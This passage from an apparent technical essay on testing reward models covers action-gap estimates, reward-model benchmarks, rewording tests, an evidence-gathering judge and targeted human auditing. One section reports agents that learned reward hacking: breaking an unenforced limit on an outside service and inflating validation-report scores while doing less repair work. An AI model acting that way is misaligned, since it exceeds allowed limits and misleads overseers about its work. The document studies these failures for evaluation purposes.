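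For a language model, a state is the prompt plus whatever part of the response the model has written so far. For a software agent, it is a point in a task, such as a half-edited spreadsheet. An action can be the next word, the next command or, in many tests, the whole response.

Nobody has a short list of features for the states of language models and software agents. A reward model's last layer typically computes a weighted sum, but in a network with 8 billion parameters the sum may cover 4,096 internal outputs, so the guarantees for linear rewards are of little use.

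Adding 5 points to the reward for every response to one prompt changes neither the ranking of those responses nor the preferences the formula predicts between them. A tester should therefore compare responses to the same prompt, just as clips in the small worlds should start in the same state.

### Estimating an action gap

In a grid world, the tester can calculate the value of every action, but with a language model they have to restart the agent from the chosen point many times and count how often it succeeds.

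Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. After it reads the error log, 8 of 10 continuations succeed. After it rewrites the file from scratch, 2 of 10 do. The estimated difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/10) ≈ 0.18.

The usual 95% interval for the difference, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.25 to 0.95. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate with so few runs, gives 0.16 to 0.80. The first step is almost certainly better, but the tester can't say by how much. If these were the only two options, their average would be 0.5 and the action gap would be 0.3, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.40.

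A language model may choose among 100,000 word fragments at any given point, and nearly all of them would be nonsense. Averaging over all of them would make almost every state look critical, so the tester has to average over only the steps that the model is likely to take.

Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take about 123 continuations of each step. Screening many states also produces false positives. If two steps both succeed half the time, ten runs of each will show a difference of 0.6 or more about 1.2% of the time, so among 1,000 such states about 12 would look critical by chance. A tester should rerun the selected states before relying on them.

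Running these continuations is slow. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, needs 3 to 6 seconds per step. At that speed, 20 continuations of 15 steps each take 15 to 30 minutes if they run one after another. *ProAct* continues with random actions instead, which is much faster but measures how well random play would do from that point. *AgentPRM* (2025) describes another common method, which gives an action a value of 1 if any of its continuations succeeds. Both steps in the bug example would get a 1, so this method wouldn't distinguish them.

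The difference can also disappear when the agent is already nearly certain to succeed or fail, whatever it does next. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) found this when it applied the method to recorded runs of an agent that repairs computer networks. Of the 102 states just before an action, 85 had an estimated value of 0 and 16 had a value of 1, so most actions seemed to make no difference. Every harmful action scored zero, because a damaging command can't lower the estimated value if the agent was going to fail anyway. The action gap in earlier sections avoids this problem because it assumes perfect behaviour after the action being judged.

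Each continuation must also be checked for success. For a bug fix, a program can do this by running the software's tests. If the reward model does the checking instead, the gap shows only what the reward model treats as important.

### Test sets as chosen states

Developers usually test a reward model on a curated set of prompts, each with responses whose correct ranking is known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, and the reward model scores four responses to each. In five of the six domains, only one response is correct, and the model must give it the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

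About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that no earlier test had used. The researchers sorted candidate prompts by quality and topic, removed any that overlapped with twenty common evaluations of language models, and narrowed about 3,000 candidates down to the final set by hand. The table includes the scores of the paper's best reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

| Domain | Items | What the reward model should prefer | How the researchers established the right answer | Best model's score |
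|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | an accurate response over subtly wrong ones | two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | a response that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding one letter | a program checked the constraint | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | the correct solution | majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | the appropriate choice between helping and refusing | written criteria and human checks | 96.7 |
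| Focus | 495 | an answer to the question asked | they generated the wrong answers from altered prompts | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | every right answer over every wrong one | manual check | 81.2 |

The overall score, 84.1, is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scored 79.5. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on this test than on the first RewardBench, a 2024 test set. Small differences within a domain mean little, because a score of 66.3 on 160 items has a margin of error of about 7 points.

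The ties domain addresses a problem seen in the small worlds, where a strict test could fail an agent for ranking equally good options differently from the human. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model may prefer red to green, but it gets full marks only if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for the right ones.

Malik and colleagues chose these items to be difficult, new and clearly right or wrong, and didn't consider how serious an error would be, so the items are not critical states in the sense of having a large action gap. Preferring a wrong account of the rules of cricket lowers the score about as much as preferring instructions for a homemade tattoo gun. The items are also not a random sample of use, so the score of 84.1 doesn't estimate how often the reward model will be right in practice.

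### Whether the scores predict results

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. The first is selection, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven standard evaluations. Benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in that quality. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the correlation may be lower among the few good models that a developer would consider.

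The second use is training, where benchmark scores predicted much less. The researchers trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on the preference data. Some reward models with top scores barely helped, because they came from a different family of networks than the model in training. Other benchmarks had the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training.

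A likely reason for the contrast is that selection chooses among responses the language model already writes, while training moves the model towards new ones. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

### Rewording the test

A test set can also have the same gaps as the training data. In every maths item of the first RewardBench, the correct response had its final answer in a box and the wrong one had it under a heading. A reward model that scored boxed answers higher would get these items right, just as a car that stops only for humans would make no mistakes on drives where every dog is with a human.

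*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) separated the two features by swapping the formats, and the accuracy of some reward models fell from over 95% to 73%. The swap was one of 28 changes that should not affect the correct ranking. Others paraphrased the text, added typing errors or put extra spaces around punctuation. Among the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

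Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward models, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows their accuracy on the original items and their average accuracy across the changes.

| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
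| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Some of the changes, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct code, are unfair tests of a reward model that will only score ordinary text. But paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's score by 5 to 12 points. A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of a few, but these drops are still too large to ignore.

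The penalty reduced the drop in every category, including for changes the model had never seen in training, but it also lowered accuracy on the original items. In the safety category, the standard model was still slightly better after the changes.

Rewording is an easy way to extend a test because the tester already knows which response should score highest. It can show that a reward depends on something irrelevant, but not that the reward fails to account for something important.

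### Gathering evidence before giving a reward

When an agent operates a computer, the tester may not see enough of the state to judge it. Suppose an agent has to add notes to every slide of a presentation and save the file. The last screenshot may show one slide with notes and nothing about the others.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, describe a reward system that looks for the missing evidence. It has two parts, a Judge and a Probe, and works as follows:

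1. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If any condition is violated, the verdict is failure. If all are satisfied, it is success.
3. Otherwise the Probe operates the computer to inspect the unresolved conditions, under instructions not to change anything, and returns what it finds.
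4. The Judge updates its marks. It can send the Probe at most twice.

A good Judge picks checks that can settle the matter quickly. One slide without notes proves failure, so it should look for such a slide instead of comparing them all. Wang and colleagues trained the Judge to do this by rewarding its verdicts:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
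| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when a check is worthwhile. If the Judge always reaches a verdict and is right with probability p without the Probe and q with it, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without a check and q − 0.3 with one. Checking therefore raises the expected reward if q is greater than 1.7p − 0.4. At p = 0.7, the Probe has to raise the chance of a correct verdict above 79%. Once p exceeds about 82%, checking lowers the expected reward even if the evidence is perfect. A developer who wanted fewer false passes would need a larger penalty for unchecked errors.

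To test the system, the researchers compared its verdicts with those of programs that inspect the computer's state directly. They used 414 recorded runs on desktop tasks, 100 on mobile tasks and 100 on web tasks, with four verdicts for each run.

| Source of the verdict | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only (ZeroGUI, majority of four) | 71.50% | 73.00% | 51.00% | 65.17% |
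| GPT-5.4 as Judge, with the Probe | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Small model as Judge, before training | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| The same model after training | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

On desktop tasks, the Probe's evidence clearly helped, raising the trained Judge's agreement with the programs from 74.09% to 82.00%. The gain from training on web tasks is only 5 verdicts out of 400, which could be chance. The researchers kept only runs whose outcome was the same in six repetitions, so agreement may be lower on cases with less consistent outcomes.

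The remaining errors matter because an agent trains on them. When Wang and colleagues used the system to train an agent, 81.4% of its verdicts were correct. At most 4.6% of all verdicts were successes marked as failures, and 0.4% were unresolved. By subtraction, at least 13.6% were false passes, which rewarded the agent for a task it had not completed. Training still raised the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts from 43.93% to 47.14%, or 9 more tasks out of 280.

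### Rewards that training exploited

A real reward can have a fault that ordinary evaluations don't detect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. No evaluation had detected a problem, and the investigation began because users complained about the model's manner.

The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI compared responses to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets, this reward gave higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to those without either word. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy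 instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and learned the habit too. The fault was mostly harmless. OpenAI doesn't describe any dedicated test of the reward before its use, so this is a failure of routine evaluation, not of a verification test. OpenAI could easily have made the comparison that exposed the fault earlier, but only if someone had already suspected a problem involving goblins.

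A reward can also be accurate and still lead to bad behaviour. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which an agent earns reward for computing jobs it completes. The instructions limit its use of an outside service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. A tester who compared the reward with the completed work would find no errors. Yet when a quarter of the training tasks rewarded breaking the limit, the agent learned to do so in 97.9% of attempts on one task, and earned more than any permitted strategy could. In another task, where the reward depended on validation reports, the agent's score approached the maximum while it did less repair work.

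Shen designed these tasks to reward violations, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. On 32 new tasks, an agent trained with a 1-point penalty for any violation completed 89.1% without a violation, compared with 53.1% for an agent trained without the penalty. The penalty requires a program that can recognise every violation.

### What carries over from the small worlds

The sampling calculation also applies in full to randomly drawn prompts because it assumes nothing about the reward's form. As before, the result no longer holds once training changes the responses.

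The limit on losses after an action-gap test still holds mathematically but is too loose to be useful. With 100,000 word fragments and a threshold of 0.01, it allows a loss of 1,000 points from a single choice in a task worth 1 point.

Nobody has shown that a few answers can determine a large reward model's scores on all other inputs, and the rewording results show that a model may misjudge a paraphrase of an item it judged correctly. None of the studies in this section tested whether states with a large action gap reveal more faults in a reward model than random prompts do.

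### Directing scarce human checks

Several studies from 2026 examine which items a person should check, but they mostly concern LLM judges, which are language models that grade the work of other models. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people when people can label only a few items. Other language models first grade every item. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all items. People label only that subset.

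Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection and needed 32.5% fewer labels. This is the clearest evidence here that choosing items can work better than checking them at random, but the method looks for typical items, not critical ones. It also relies on the other models, so if they all fail on the same items as the judge, nothing directs the selection towards those items.

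*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the idea of critical states. Its system estimates how likely a judge's verdict is to match a person's, sends uncertain cases to people, and uses their answers to revise its estimates for similar cases. But a wrong verdict that the system confidently trusts is less likely to reach a person, and the reward of the car that ignores lone dogs would produce such verdicts.

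Random selection guards against this if every item keeps some chance of a human check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines judges' grades with randomised human audits. In one experiment, all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items, but the method's statistical guarantee still held because it depends on the random audits and not on the judges' accuracy. The method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives tested, and the reduction was largest when the budget for human labels was smallest.
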